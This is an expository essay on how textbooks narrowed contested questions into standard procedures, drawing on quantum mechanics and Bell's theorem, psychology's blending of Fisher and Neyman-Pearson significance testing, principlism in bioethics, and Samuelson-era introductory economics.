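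Comparisons with other countries partly test the two explanations. Enrolments also surged in Britain and the Soviet Union, and textbooks from there had few discussion questions until enrolments fell. France, West Germany and Austria had no comparable surge, and physicists there kept writing long chapters on interpretation. This fits Kaiser's explanation, class size, but it also fits Forman's, military patronage, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were the first three countries to build nuclear weapons. The timing fits both explanations too, because American military funding and enrolments fell together around 1970. The best evidence for class size comes from comparing American courses taught in the same years, since departments with small classes had the same military patrons, though they may have received less funding from them.

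Another explanation is that no experiment could settle the dispute. Albert Messiah told students in his influential textbook of the late 1950s that it could "no longer be decided by any further experimental observations". The lack of a decisive experiment made the subject easy to drop, but it can't explain why teachers dropped it when they did, because there was no such experiment in the 1930s either, when examiners still asked about it.

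Calculation was also very successful, and physicists had plenty of new nuclei and particles whose properties they could calculate. A Berkeley physicist who had learned from Schiff's book recalled being "perfectly happy" with it and busy enough to avoid speculating about the theory's true meaning. Physicists therefore probably welcomed the change. But calculation was just as successful in the 1970s, when the discussion questions returned, so its success alone doesn't seem to explain why they had disappeared.

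It is harder to show that the teaching then narrowed research. American courses may have made physicists neglect questions of interpretation more, but they did not start the neglect. In 1935, Einstein and two colleagues published their best-known argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and physicists largely ignored it, even though Caltech students were still answering questions about observation. In Europe, where textbooks continued to discuss interpretation, leading physicists were as hostile to hidden variables as anyone in America. Wolfgang Pauli, for example, dismissed Bohm's hidden-variable ideas as "artificial metaphysics" (Freire 2006, *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*).

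### Bell's theorem

In 1952, a year after his textbook came out, Bohm published a theory in which particles follow definite paths. This hidden-variable theory reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics, although most physicists believed that the mathematician John von Neumann had proved such a theory impossible. John Bell, a physicist from Belfast, wanted to know what was wrong with von Neumann's proof. In 1953 he offered to give a talk at Birmingham on either the foundations of quantum theory or particle accelerators. His supervisor, Rudolf Peierls, chose accelerators, and Bell did not return to the problem for ten years.

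Bell then found a way to test a large class of hidden-variable theories. Suppose a source sends pairs of photons to two distant polarisers. The experimenter on the left chooses between two angles, and so does the one on the right. A result is +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. Assume that each photon carries a definite result for both angles, and that the choice on one side can't affect the result on the other. Call the left photon's two results $A$ and $A'$, and the right photon's $B$ and $B'$. For each pair of photons, define

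$$S = AB - AB' + A'B + A'B' = A(B - B') + A'(B + B').$$

Since $B$ and $B'$ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. So $S$ is always 2 or −2, and its average must lie between −2 and 2. Experimenters can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but they can average each product over many pairs and combine the averages. For suitable angles, quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. Its predictions for such "entangled" photons conflict with the assumptions above.

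Bell published a version of this result in 1965, and few people noticed. Léon Rosenfeld, an ally of Bohr, told him he was wasting his talent. In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt showed how to test the theorem with photons. Clauser and Stuart Freedman did so at Berkeley in 1972, and their results agreed with quantum mechanics. Holt's results at Harvard did not, but those of two further experiments in 1976 did. In the early 1980s, one of Alain Aspect's experiments near Paris gave an $S$ of 2.697 ± 0.015. In another, his team switched the photons between polarisers while they were in flight, to make it harder for one side to influence the other.

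*Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022), by the historian Olival Freire Junior, describes Aspect's work as a turning point in the subject's reputation. Until then, working on it could still damage a career. Clauser had trouble finding a permanent post because American physicists doubted that these experiments were "real physics", and when Aspect came to discuss his plans, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position. Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in 2022. Entanglement is now the basis of much of quantum information, the study of how to compute and communicate with quantum states.

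The collapse in enrolments came too late to have started this revival. American physics doctorates peaked in 1971, when 1,053 job seekers competed for 53 posts on one placement register, and had fallen by 47 per cent by 1980. Clauser and his colleagues proposed their test in 1969, at the height of the boom. Shimony was unusual in having doctorates in both philosophy and physics, but Horne and Holt were doctoral students at American universities.

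In *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, Kaiser argues that a group of young physicists who met at Berkeley from 1975, many of them interested in telepathy, rescued Bell's theorem from obscurity. Schweber (2011) rejects this in a review of the book, pointing to the work of 1969 and a 350-page survey of hidden-variable theories from 1973. The review does credit Nick Herbert, who was on the edge of the group, with a faulty 1979 proposal for faster-than-light signalling. In refuting it, physicists found that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, a result that now helps protect quantum encryption.

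### Interpretation in current textbooks

Beck (2025), in *How to be an orthodox quantum mechanic*, scored 33 well-known textbooks, first published between 1930 and 2019, on whether they accept 12 statements about what quantum mechanics means. About 92 per cent accept that measurement inherently disturbs a system, 85 per cent that the wave function is a complete description, and 77 per cent that it collapses. Only two books reject collapse outright. These positions have changed little in nearly a century, although newer books give interpretation more space and differ more on the uncertainty principle. Rival interpretations still appear mostly in research papers.

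Beck chose many of the books from Wikipedia and Amazon lists. The averages leave out a textbook by Leslie Ballentine that disagrees with nearly everything the others accept, so the results somewhat overstate how much the textbooks agree. Schiff and Bohm receive the same score on 10 of the 12 statements, and Schiff doesn't mention the other two. The postwar move from Bohm's style to Schiff's removed most of the discussion, but students would have found much the same answers in both books.

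Teaching that pays more attention to concepts can still leave out the question of what quantum mechanics means. In 2006, three physicists proposed ways to improve students' understanding of quantum mechanics, but they treated a working understanding as separate from the foundational issues. Griffiths (2007), in *Approaches for improving students' understanding of quantum mechanics*, objected that teachers who do not understand the foundations pass on their own misconceptions. Norsen (2007), in a letter under the same title, doubted that the two kinds of understanding are so distinct.

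### What the narrowing cost and what it bought

Students became much more skilled. Kaiser notes that later editions of Schiff's book set beginning graduate students problems that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. But students spent less time on what the equations meant, and people like Good and Clauser found it harder to make a career of studying that question.

The neglect may also have delayed Bell's theorem. The argument above needs only simple algebra, and Bohm's theory, which prompted it, was available in 1952, so someone could perhaps have found the theorem ten years earlier. But American courses were not responsible for which topics Peierls preferred to hear about in Birmingham. An earlier theorem would also have been harder to test. Clauser's first experiment collected data for about 200 hours. Edward Fry and Randall Thompson needed 80 minutes in 1976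 because they had a tunable laser, and Aspect, with two of them, needed 100 seconds. Those lasers came from quantum optics, which was also useful for weapons.

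## What happens when a textbook turns a dispute into a procedure?

A physics student could skip the argument over what quantum mechanics means and still calculate correctly. From the 1940s, psychology students also learned statistics as a procedure, without the argument over how to test a hypothesis. In that argument, though, the two sides could reach different conclusions from the same data. In bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, a 1979 textbook also gave doctors and hospital committees four principles to apply, while philosophers still disagreed about the theories behind them.

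### Two ways to test a hypothesis

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed his significance test in the 1920s, largely for experiments in agriculture and genetics. The researcher starts with a null hypothesis, such as that a fertiliser makes no difference, and calculates how often results at least as extreme as the actual one would occur if that hypothesis were true. This probability is the p-value, and a small one counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The test does not specify an alternative hypothesis. In 1935 Fisher described 5 per cent as a usual and convenient threshold, and wrote that experimenters were prepared to ignore results that failed to reach it. *Mindless statistics*, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2004), recounts that by the 1950s Fisher had changed his mind and told researchers to report the exact p-value and use their judgement.

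Jerzy Neyman, a Polish mathematician, and Egon Pearson, a British statistician, turned the test into a choice between two specified hypotheses. Before collecting data, the researcher decides how much risk of each of two errors to accept. A Type I error means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its probability is α. A Type II error means keeping the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, and its probability is β. The power of a test is 1 − β, its chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. The right balance between α and β depends on how serious each error would be, and it determines how much data the researcher needs.

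For Neyman, the outcome of a test was a decision and implied nothing about what anyone should believe. A manufacturer may stop a production line after a bad sample while still believing the machines are probably fine. Neyman (1957) called "inductive reasoning" a misnomer and preferred "inductive behavior". Fisher thought this suited factories but not science, where nobody repeats the same experiment indefinitely. He called Neyman's position "childish", and Neyman replied that some of Fisher's tests were "worse than useless". The quarrel was partly personal. The statistician David Cox, whom Deborah Mayo quotes in *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018), thought Neyman and Pearson had first set out to clarify Fisher's writing, and Fisher was still encouraging them in 1932. Relations soured after Neyman wrote a paper on experimental design that Fisher disliked, and working in the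 same building made them worse.

### One experiment, tested both ways

Suppose a school compares a new way of teaching reading with its old one. It forms 20 pairs of similar pupils and picks one pupil from each pair at random for the new method. In 14 pairs, that pupil scores higher. If the methods are equally good, each pair is like a coin toss, so the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{60{,}460}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.058.$$

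On Fisher's later view, the school should report 0.058. That is some evidence against the null hypothesis, and probably a good reason to run another experiment.

On Neyman and Pearson's view, the school should first have asked how much better the new method would have to be to matter. Suppose it wants to detect a method that wins in 70 per cent of pairs. It can then choose between rules such as these:

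| Adopt the new method if it wins at least | α | β | Power | Decision after 14 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 pairs | 13.2% | 22.8% | 77.2% | Adopt |
| 14 pairs | 5.8% | 39.2% | 60.8% | Adopt |
| 15 pairs | 2.1% | 58.4% | 41.6% | Keep the old method |

A school that could easily drop the new method after a year might require it to win at least 13 pairs, while one that would have to retrain all its teachers might require 15. After 14 wins, the first school adopts the method and the second does not, although the p-value is 0.058 in both cases. A school that found all these error rates too high could recruit more pupils. With a little over 50 pairs, it could keep α below 5 per cent and β below 10 per cent.

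The theories also treat strong results differently. Under Neyman and Pearson's theory, if the rule requires at least 15 wins, then 15 wins and 19 wins lead to the same decision with the same error rates, but Fisher's p-value falls from 0.021 for 15 wins to 0.00002 for 19.

### How psychology textbooks combined the theories

Fisher's ideas reached American researchers through statisticians such as George Snedecor at Iowa State College, and then psychologists began writing their own textbooks. The most widely read was probably J. P. Guilford's *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education* (1942). Neyman and Pearson's theory became better known after the Second World War, so authors had two incompatible accounts to explain. According to *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018), a few textbooks taught both, including one from 1952 by R. L. Anderson and T. A. Bancroft. Most blended them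 into a single method without mentioning that its parts came from people who disagreed. The index of Guilford's 1965 edition lists about 100 authors but neither Neyman nor Pearson.

Gigerenzer calls the resulting method the "null ritual". In every study, the student sets up a null hypothesis of no difference without specifying what the research hypothesis predicts. If the p-value is below 5 per cent, the student rejects the null hypothesis and accepts the research hypothesis. In the reading experiment, 14 wins would be "not significant" and 15 would be "p < 0.05". The student could follow every step without learning that the test had only a 42 per cent chance of detecting the improvement the school cared about.

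Both sides objected to mechanical testing. Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1933 that the balance between the two errors "must be left to the investigator", as *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a review of significance thresholds, points out. Pearson later explained that they had deliberately left room in their mathematics for personal judgement, which the textbook method replaced with a 5 per cent threshold.

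Some critics reject the story of a merger. *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson* (2025) argues that psychologists kept Fisher's method and that Neyman and Pearson's never gained traction among them. Fisher had already described the 5 per cent threshold in 1935 and advised ignoring results that missed it, which supports this view. But Perezgonzalez (2015), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, argues that the textbook method follows Neyman and Pearson in its procedure and Fisher in its philosophy. On either account, most students learned one method as though it were the whole of statistics. Brian Haig similarly writes in *Tests of statistical significance made sound* (2016) that psychologists assume there is one unified theory because their textbooks present one.

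### What students thought a p-value meant

Guilford wrote that a test would show whether a hypothesis "is probably correct" or "probably wrong". A p-value can't show this, because its calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose schools test 100 new teaching methods, of which 10 win in 70 per cent of pairs on average and 90 are no better than the old ones. If a method has to win in at least 15 of 20 pairs to pass, about four of the 10 better methods pass, and so do about two of the other 90. Nearly a third of the significant results are false alarms, even though they all have p-values below 0.05. A better method that passes has only a 42 per cent chance of passing again if the experiment is repeated.

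In 2002, Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss showed people at six German psychology departments six false statements about what a p-value of 0.01 means. One was that repeating the experiment would give a significant result 99 per cent of the time. Each of the 44 students accepted at least one statement, as did 90 per cent of the 39 professors and lecturers and 80 per cent of the 30 people who taught statistics. Gigerenzer concludes that the students learned these errors from their teachers, who had learned them from books like Guilford's.

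These errors are common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including people who taught research methods. They also found that some of the surveys used confusing questions and some marked a wrong answer as correct.

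However, Gigerenzer's own summary of the surveys contains evidence against the inheritance theory. Some of the surveys covered confidence intervals, Neyman's method for giving a range of plausible values for a quantity. In a Dutch survey, 66 per cent of first-year students who had never taken a course in statistical inference misunderstood what such an interval implies about repeated experiments, compared with 79 per cent of master's students who had taken one. In a Spanish survey, the corresponding figures were 71 and 63 per cent. People evidently make this mistake without a textbook. They want to know how likely a claim is to be true, and they take whatever number they get as the answer. Textbooks like Guilford's reinforced the mistake but probably did not create it.

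### Experiments too small to find anything

The textbook method left out statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect, and researchers ignored it. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a review of the studies in the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. He found that the median study had a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

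Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer checked the journal again for 1984 and reported in *Do studies of statistical power have an effect on the power of studies?* (1989) that median power had fallen to 37 per cent. They attributed the decline to procedures that use a stricter threshold when a study includes many tests, which prevents false alarms but reduces power unless the researcher collects more data. Researchers mentioned power in only two of 64 experiments and estimated it in none. They generally treated a non-significant result as confirming the null hypothesis, which is like concluding from 14 wins out of 20 that the new reading method doesn't work.

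Researchers had plenty of opportunity to learn about statistical power by then. Citations of Cohen's book on power rose from four in 1971 to 214 in 1987, and Cohen (1992) noted that the topic had reached popular statistics textbooks. Gigerenzer observes that textbooks that explain power tend to leave it out of their examples. If Kuhn was right that students learn mainly from solved problems, the omission could explain why the explanations had so little effect. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing students whose examples included power with students whose examples did not.

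Researchers may also have run small studies because testing 50 pairs of pupils is more trouble than testing 20. Gigerenzer replies that researchers who cared only about their careers would have increased power, since they needed significant results to publish. This isn't entirely convincing, because a researcher with limited money might get more significant results from five small studies than from one large one, especially if each study measured several things. But that wouldn't explain why researchers treated non-significant results as evidence of no effect, which suggests that many of them did not understand power.

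### Administrators, publishers and editors

Few psychology articles used significance testing before 1940, but in 1955 and 1956 more than 80 per cent of articles in four leading journals did. Guilford's book came out early in this period, so the timing fits the idea that textbooks helped significance testing spread.

Many psychologists wanted such a method before the book appeared. In the 1930s, American psychologists got much of their funding from educational administrators, who wanted to know whether a new teaching method improved average performance. Psychologists therefore began comparing groups and needed a way to decide whether a difference between averages was real. Educational psychologists and parapsychologists were among the first to adopt Fisher's test, while psychologists of perception, who studied individuals in detail, resisted it for years. German professors felt no pressure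 to prove their usefulness to schools, and German psychology adopted the test later, under American influence after the war. These differences suggest that the textbooks supplied something many psychologists already wanted, but they don't explain why the textbooks left out statistical power, which would have been useful to school administrators.

Publishers may have pushed textbooks toward a single procedure. Gigerenzer asked a well-known textbook author why he had deleted a chapter on Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses, and a sentence naming Fisher, Neyman and Pearson. The author said that his publisher had insisted on a single recipe. The story is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed man defending his own book, and it is weak evidence about publishers in the 1940s.

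Journal editors also enforced the method. In 1962 Arthur Melton, editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, wrote an editorial that asked for p-values below 0.01 and treated them as a measure of whether a result would repeat. Most articles already used significance tests by then, so the editorial cannot have started the habit, though Melton may have been applying the same standard for years. Some psychologists avoided the requirement by founding their own journals. Followers of B. F. Skinner started one to publish their experiments on how rewards shape the behaviour of individual animals, and mathematical psychologists started another.

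Geoffrey Loftus tried the opposite policy as editor of *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997. He asked authors to show their data in figures with error bars instead of routinely calculating p-values. Under his predecessor, 53 per cent of articles had relied entirely on the null ritual. The share fell to 32 per cent under Loftus, then rose to about half under his successor and reached 55 per cent in 2000. An editor could change what people published, at least while in office. Loftus estimated that he had requested about 300 confidence intervals and calculated about 100 himself, because many authors did not know how. Others were anxious about giving up their p-values, perhaps with good reason, since their next paper might go to an editor like Melton.

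### Is it wrong to combine them?

The statistician Erich Lehmann, a former student of Neyman's, argued in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (1993) that the two theories have basic philosophical differences but complement each other in practice and can be combined. The school could use Neyman and Pearson's theory to decide how many pairs of pupils it needs, then report Fisher's exact p-value so that other schools can judge the evidence for themselves.

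This is a good reply to anyone who objects to every mixture of the two theories, but it doesn't justify the null ritual. Lehmann's approach keeps power, which the ritual drops, and doesn't need a fixed 5 per cent threshold. Its users must also know both theories well enough to choose between their parts, which students who had never heard of the dispute could not do.

Textbooks have improved in some ways. Kingston, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?*, searched nine statistics textbooks that sold well or were used at large universities. Five include an explicit warning that researchers can never prove the null hypothesis. One, *Introduction to the New Statistics*, has estimation in its subtitle, so publishers now accept more than one procedure. But Kingston and colleagues found that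 none of the nine explicitly connects statistics to epistemology, the study of how people can know things, even though Fisher and Neyman's argument over reasoning and behaviour was largely epistemological.

### Four principles for medicine

Bioethics had few institutions before the Hastings Center opened in New York State in 1969 and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1970. The National Academies describe the two centres as the main source of academic bioethics. In 1972, Americans learned that government researchers had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis in order to study the disease. A federal commission then drew up rules for research on people, and its Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

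Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who had helped write the report, published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with the theologian James Childress in the same year. Their principles were respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and Childress towards a theory based on duties, but they could still agree on the principles and hoped that doctors and nurses would too.

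Suppose a patient with gangrene in one foot refuses an amputation, understanding that she will probably die without it. Respect for autonomy favours accepting her decision, while beneficence favours trying to change her mind. Nonmaleficence could count on either side, since both the operation and the infection would harm her. A hospital committee can go through the list of principles in half an hour and write down its reasons for others to check, but the list includes no rule for deciding which principle should take priority.

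The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert considered this a fundamental defect. In a 1990 critique, they called the approach "principlism" and argued that its principles don't guide action at all. In their view, each principle named a loose collection of things to consider. The principles could conflict, and no unified theory connected them or showed how to resolve the conflict. Clouser complained that each took the central idea of a great theory, such as autonomy from Immanuel Kant or justice from John Rawls, without the rest of the theory. Gert had been developing an alternative based on moral rules since 1966, more than a decade before the textbook came out. Hospitals therefore had another option, but it required them to learn a general theory of ethics first.

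### Why the principles spread

Teaching certainly helped bioethics become a field. For nearly fifty years, the Kennedy Institute ran a week-long intensive summer course of lectures and discussions, with participants from every continent (*Continuing and Professional Education*). The shorter 2024 course still had lectures called "Autonomy" and "Beneficence" on its first day (*About IBC45 (2024)*). *Forming Bioethics* (Piarulli, 2012) argues that Beauchamp and Childress's textbook, more than any other, gave bioethics the structure it needed to become a recognisable field. The book clearly influenced teaching, as *Principlism* (Lindridge) describes the four principles as common to many undergraduate clinical programmes. It is much harder to show that the book changed the research questions bioethicists chose, because nobody has compared people who trained with it and people who did not.

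In *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, the sociologist John Evans (2000) attributes the spread of principlism to what institutions needed. He argues that Western governments encourage the idea that decisions affecting the public should follow a structure that even people far from the case can understand and verify. A list of principles suits this purpose well. An official who has never met the patient with gangrene can check whether the committee considered her autonomy, but cannot easily check whether it showed good judgement. The Belmont Report supports Evans's explanation, because a federal commission chose to work with principles before anyone could have learned them from the textbook.

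American psychologists had faced a similar demand from school administrators in the 1930s. In both fields, people who could not judge the details of a case wanted assurance that the decision did not depend on personal opinion. This demand probably favoured a procedure over an open argument more than any author's intentions did.

*The History of Bioethics* argues that principles drawn from a supposedly universal morality made civic oversight of research possible, but also pushed out religious counsel and helped quiet radical political criticism of science. For example, a theologian who thought people in medicine were asking the wrong questions would have had little to contribute to a committee working through four headings.

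### How the authors answered their critics

Beauchamp and Childress replied that people with very different moral theories often agree about principles when they judge cases or write policies, so a shared theory matters less in practice than Clouser and Gert supposed. They also came to base the principles on a "common morality", the norms that all morally serious people share. John Arras (2010), in *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, points out that they treat this morality as a foundation, whereas Rawls did not treat the moral judgements he started from that way. A common morality gives the principles a shared source, but it doesn't settle what to do about the patient's foot.

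Other critics preferred casuistry, which means reasoning from earlier cases much as lawyers reason from precedents. By their 2009 edition, Beauchamp and Childress had accepted that casuistry plays an important role in applying principles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Albert Jonsen, a leading casuist, had meanwhile accepted a role for principles. The Kennedy Institute's course also introduced a case-based format in 2026, according to its announcement for the next course, *IBC48 will take place June 8-10, 2027*. Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, called principlism "The Borg of Bioethics", after the *Star Trek* aliens who absorb everyone they meet.

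Absorbing critics is better than leaving their names out of the index. Bioethicists kept arguing about principlism in public, and Childress contributed an essay to *A Matter of Principles?*, a book meant to support the case against it. Even so, the book's reviewer in First Things considered the teaching benefits of the principles "considerable". Because the debate was so public, a specialist in bioethics could hardly miss it, whereas a psychologist of the 1950s could easily have a successful career without hearing of Neyman. It is less clear how much of the argument reaches a nursing student who spends one afternoon on the four principles.

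The drawbacks of the simple method are also harder to measure in bioethics. Cohen could calculate the power of published experiments, and psychologists could have discovered many of their false positives by repeating studies, although a 1959 analysis of 362 psychology articles found no attempted replications. A hospital committee has no comparable way to test whether it gives too much weight to autonomy.

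## Has reforming the introductory economics course changed economics?

Economists have argued publicly about their introductory course since the 1940s, and some have rewritten it. If an introductory course shapes research, research should change after reformers change the course and be slow to change otherwise.

The modern course dates from 1948, when Paul Samuelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published his textbook *Economics*. In *Credo of a Lucky Textbook Author*, Samuelson (1997) recalled that 800 MIT students had to take a year of economics and hated it. His department head asked him to write something they would like and to leave out whatever he wished. Samuelson thought the existing books were at least 15 years out of date. While thousands of banks were failing in the Great Depression, the best-selling textbooks still taught Say's Law, the doctrine that production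 creates enough demand to buy everything produced.

Samuelson gave priority to John Maynard Keynes's theory of how a whole economy can get stuck with high unemployment. In its simplest form, income settles at the level where the amount people want to save equals the amount businesses want to invest. If people save a fraction $s$ of their income $Y$, and businesses invest a fixed amount $I$, then

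$$sY = I, \quad\text{so}\quad Y = \frac{I}{s}.$$

In the paradox of thrift, everyone tries to save more, but income falls and total saving does not rise. If investment is fixed at 20 billion dollars and people save 20 per cent of their income, income is 100 billion. If they save 25 per cent, income falls to 80 billion and total saving is still 20 billion. Supply and demand, until then the usual starting point, first appeared on page 447 of Samuelson's 1948 textbook. VoxEU's *Another Samuelson 1948 moment*, in which the economists Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin summarise their own research on textbooks, notes that ten pages later Samuelson told readers this was all there was to the doctrine of supply and demand.

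Samuelson's textbook can't be the reason researchers took up Keynes, because many had done so before it came out. Keynes published his theory in 1936. In 1947 Samuelson defended his draft by saying that 90 per cent of active academic economists under 50 had used its methods over the past decade. He was answering critics and may have exaggerated, but the change had clearly begun among researchers before he brought it to students.

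### Two Keynesian textbooks under attack

Lorie Tarshis, a Canadian who had attended Keynes's lectures for four years, published a Keynesian textbook a year before Samuelson did. Stanford University's *Memorial Resolution Lorie Tarshis* describes the campaign against the book. Rose Wilder Lane, a conservative publicist, wrote a long hostile review in August 1947. Merwin Hart, the president of a lobbying group called the National Economic Council, sent the review to university trustees, administrators and congressmen to stop colleges from using the book. One Stanford trustee warned that if Tarshis was right, the university's endowment income would soon not have "enough purchasing power to buy a package of cigarettes".

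At least 100 colleges had adopted Tarshis's book before the campaign reached full strength, but demand then fell sharply. *The “Textbook Controversy”* calls this political suppression. The campaign certainly aimed to suppress the book, but Samuelson's appeared at the same time and took much of the market, so it is hard to tell how many sales Tarshis lost to each. The campaign failed to keep Keynesian economics out of the classroom, since Samuelson's book, which replaced Tarshis's, was Keynesian too.

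Members of MIT's board of trustees read Samuelson's draft in 1947, and one of them, the DuPont executive Walter Beadle, listed passages he considered too favourable to government. None of the passages he quoted appeared in the published book. MIT's president otherwise defended Samuelson and warned that interfering with what professors published would lead to mass resignations. *Negotiating the “Middle-of-the-Road” Position* (Giraud, 2014) argues that Samuelson, his publisher and MIT deliberately gave the book a moderate stance in response to such pressure. By August 1948 the publisher had printed 45,000 copies, and Yale, Princeton and Harvard were using it.

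### Why later textbooks looked like Samuelson's

Other textbook authors copied Samuelson. *The eleven principles of economics* describes how Keynesian theory, with its emphasis on full employment and the business cycle, became standard in introductory textbooks. Samuelson also revised his textbook about every three years, which kept its examples current and made used copies less attractive.

In 1988 the economist Joseph Stiglitz complained that most textbooks were still clones of Samuelson's. In *On the Market for Principles of Economics Textbooks*, he blamed competition between publishers for producing too many similar mainstream books and too few that differed from them. A lecturer who switches to a book with the same chapters in the same order can keep most of the old lectures, so publishers have good reason to imitate the market leader. David Colander, another textbook author, coined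 the term "15 per cent rule" for the limit on how far a new book could depart from the others and still sell.

The standard did change over time, partly through Samuelson's own revisions. As fear of another depression faded, he moved supply and demand to the front of his textbook. Supply and demand diagrams made up a fifth of the analytical figures in the first edition and over a third in the 1998 edition, which he wrote with William Nordhaus. The usual starting point became a competitive market, where nobody is big enough to influence the price and the price adjusts until buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer.

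### Comparing textbooks with research

Bowles and Carlin (2020) measured how far the course had drifted from research in *What Students Learn in Economics 101*. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each group is called a "topic", and each word's weight is its share of the topic's words. Suppose "tariff" makes up 3 per cent of the words in a trade topic and none in an insurance topic, while "risk" makes up 0.2 per cent of the first and 3 per cent of the second. A chapter in which 1.5 per cent of the words are "tariff" and 1.6 per cent are "risk" is then about half trade and half insurance. A real model does this for thousands of words at once, and people name the topics afterwards.

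Bowles and Carlin extracted topics from 27,436 research articles published in major journals between 1900 and 2014, then estimated each topic's share of each textbook. The older books were Samuelson's first edition and the 1930 edition of a text by Richard Ely and others, which had dominated the American market before Samuelson's. The modern ones included textbooks by Gregory Mankiw, by Paul Krugman and Robin Wells, and by Daron Acemoglu, David Laibson and John List. Bowles and Carlin also included *The Economy*, a free textbook to which they had both contributed.

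The comparison confirmed that Samuelson's book was new in 1948 mainly because of its attention to total demand in the economy. It also showed that fluctuations in total demand, studies of particular industries, and the response of supply and demand to prices all had large weights in mid-century research but had almost disappeared from recent articles. Recent researchers wrote much more about strategic interaction between people with different information, about game theory and behaviour, and about statistical methods. Only the stability of equilibrium had substantial weight in both periods.

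The modern textbooks still gave substantial space to market structure, supply and demand, and fluctuations in demand. They covered game theory, behaviour and the comparison of developing countries, but much less than *The Economy* did. They had less on changing institutions and democratic politics, and largely lacked its material on innovation and economic history.

A topic model counts words, so it can't distinguish a chapter that defends competitive markets from one that attacks them. A gap between teaching and research also isn't necessarily a fault. Physics students still learn about balls on inclined planes because the results are settled and useful, even though physicists stopped researching them long ago. The same may be true of supply and demand in economics. Bowles and Carlin make a better argument about the order of topics, which is that a student who starts with the competitive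 market will tend to see monopoly, hidden information and unemployment as exceptions to it. Mankiw, who defends the standard course, agrees that order matters, because people tend to give more weight to what they learn first.

### Research moved on anyway

Economists changed their research without needing a new first course. Stiglitz and others developed the economics of information while most students were learning from Samuelson or his imitators. Samuelson's textbook and one by Richard Lipsey were dismissive of experiments in economics, but economists ran thousands of them, and Vernon Smith shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2002. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Words of economics*, since the 1960s economists have brought crime, fertility and discrimination into the core of the discipline, and macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, has become a smaller share of published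 research. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics and found that topics tend to grow, peak and then decline. If the first course had fixed researchers' interests, popular topics should have lasted longer.

Mankiw himself is a small counterexample. In *Reflections of a Textbook Author* (2019), he recalls learning the paradox of thrift from Samuelson's book in 1977. He now first teaches his own students nearly the opposite, that higher saving pays for more investment and eventually raises income. He thinks both answers have some truth, depending on the circumstances. His textbook also followed research. The first edition did not mention behavioural economics, which uses psychology to explain economic decisions, and he added a section on it in the third, once the subject was established.

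The introductory course probably influenced research so little because few of its students become researchers, and those who do then spend years in graduate school. Bowles and Carlin point out that doctoral programmes already teach most of the tools missing from the introductory books. The course may matter more to people who never study economics again, including judges, whose economics training is better evidence of the effect a course can have.

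Graduate school has its own narrowing effect. For *The Making of an Economist* (1987), Colander and Arjo Klamer asked 212 graduate students at six leading American departments how important various qualities were for getting on the fast track. Of these students, 65 per cent said that being good at solving problems was very important, and 57 per cent said the same of excellence in mathematics. Only 3 per cent said so of a thorough knowledge of the economy, which 68 per cent called unimportant. These answers show what students believed their departments rewarded, not what they cared about themselves. But a student who held these beliefs would have had little reason to spend a year learning how banks work.

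Even that did not determine the direction of research. Only 16 per cent of the students thought interest and skill in empirical research were very important for success, yet economists then turned increasingly to data. Faster computers and larger datasets made such work easier. Giving students an easy-to-use tool in a course has a similar effect, but these tools came from outside the course.

The first course may still influence who becomes an economist. *Core and periphery in the reform of Econ 101* (2019) argues that the few students who do well with lectures and formal models go on to teach economics. If so, the course could preserve a style of reasoning even while its graduates moved freely between subjects. That would fit the high value that Colander and Klamer's students placed on mathematics, although graduate admissions could explain it just as well. Research on information or inequality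 might have grown sooner with a different first course, so the growth of new topics doesn't prove that the old one was harmless. But that growth is evidence against the idea that a standard first course can hold a whole discipline to its agenda for decades.

### CORE updates the single course

CORE, the project behind *The Economy*, set out to close the gap that Bowles and Carlin measured. According to the IMF (2024), Carlin, Bowles and other economists founded it in 2013, after many people had come to feel that economics teaching was failing students. The founders wanted a free course that reflected current research and dealt with problems such as climate change and inequality.

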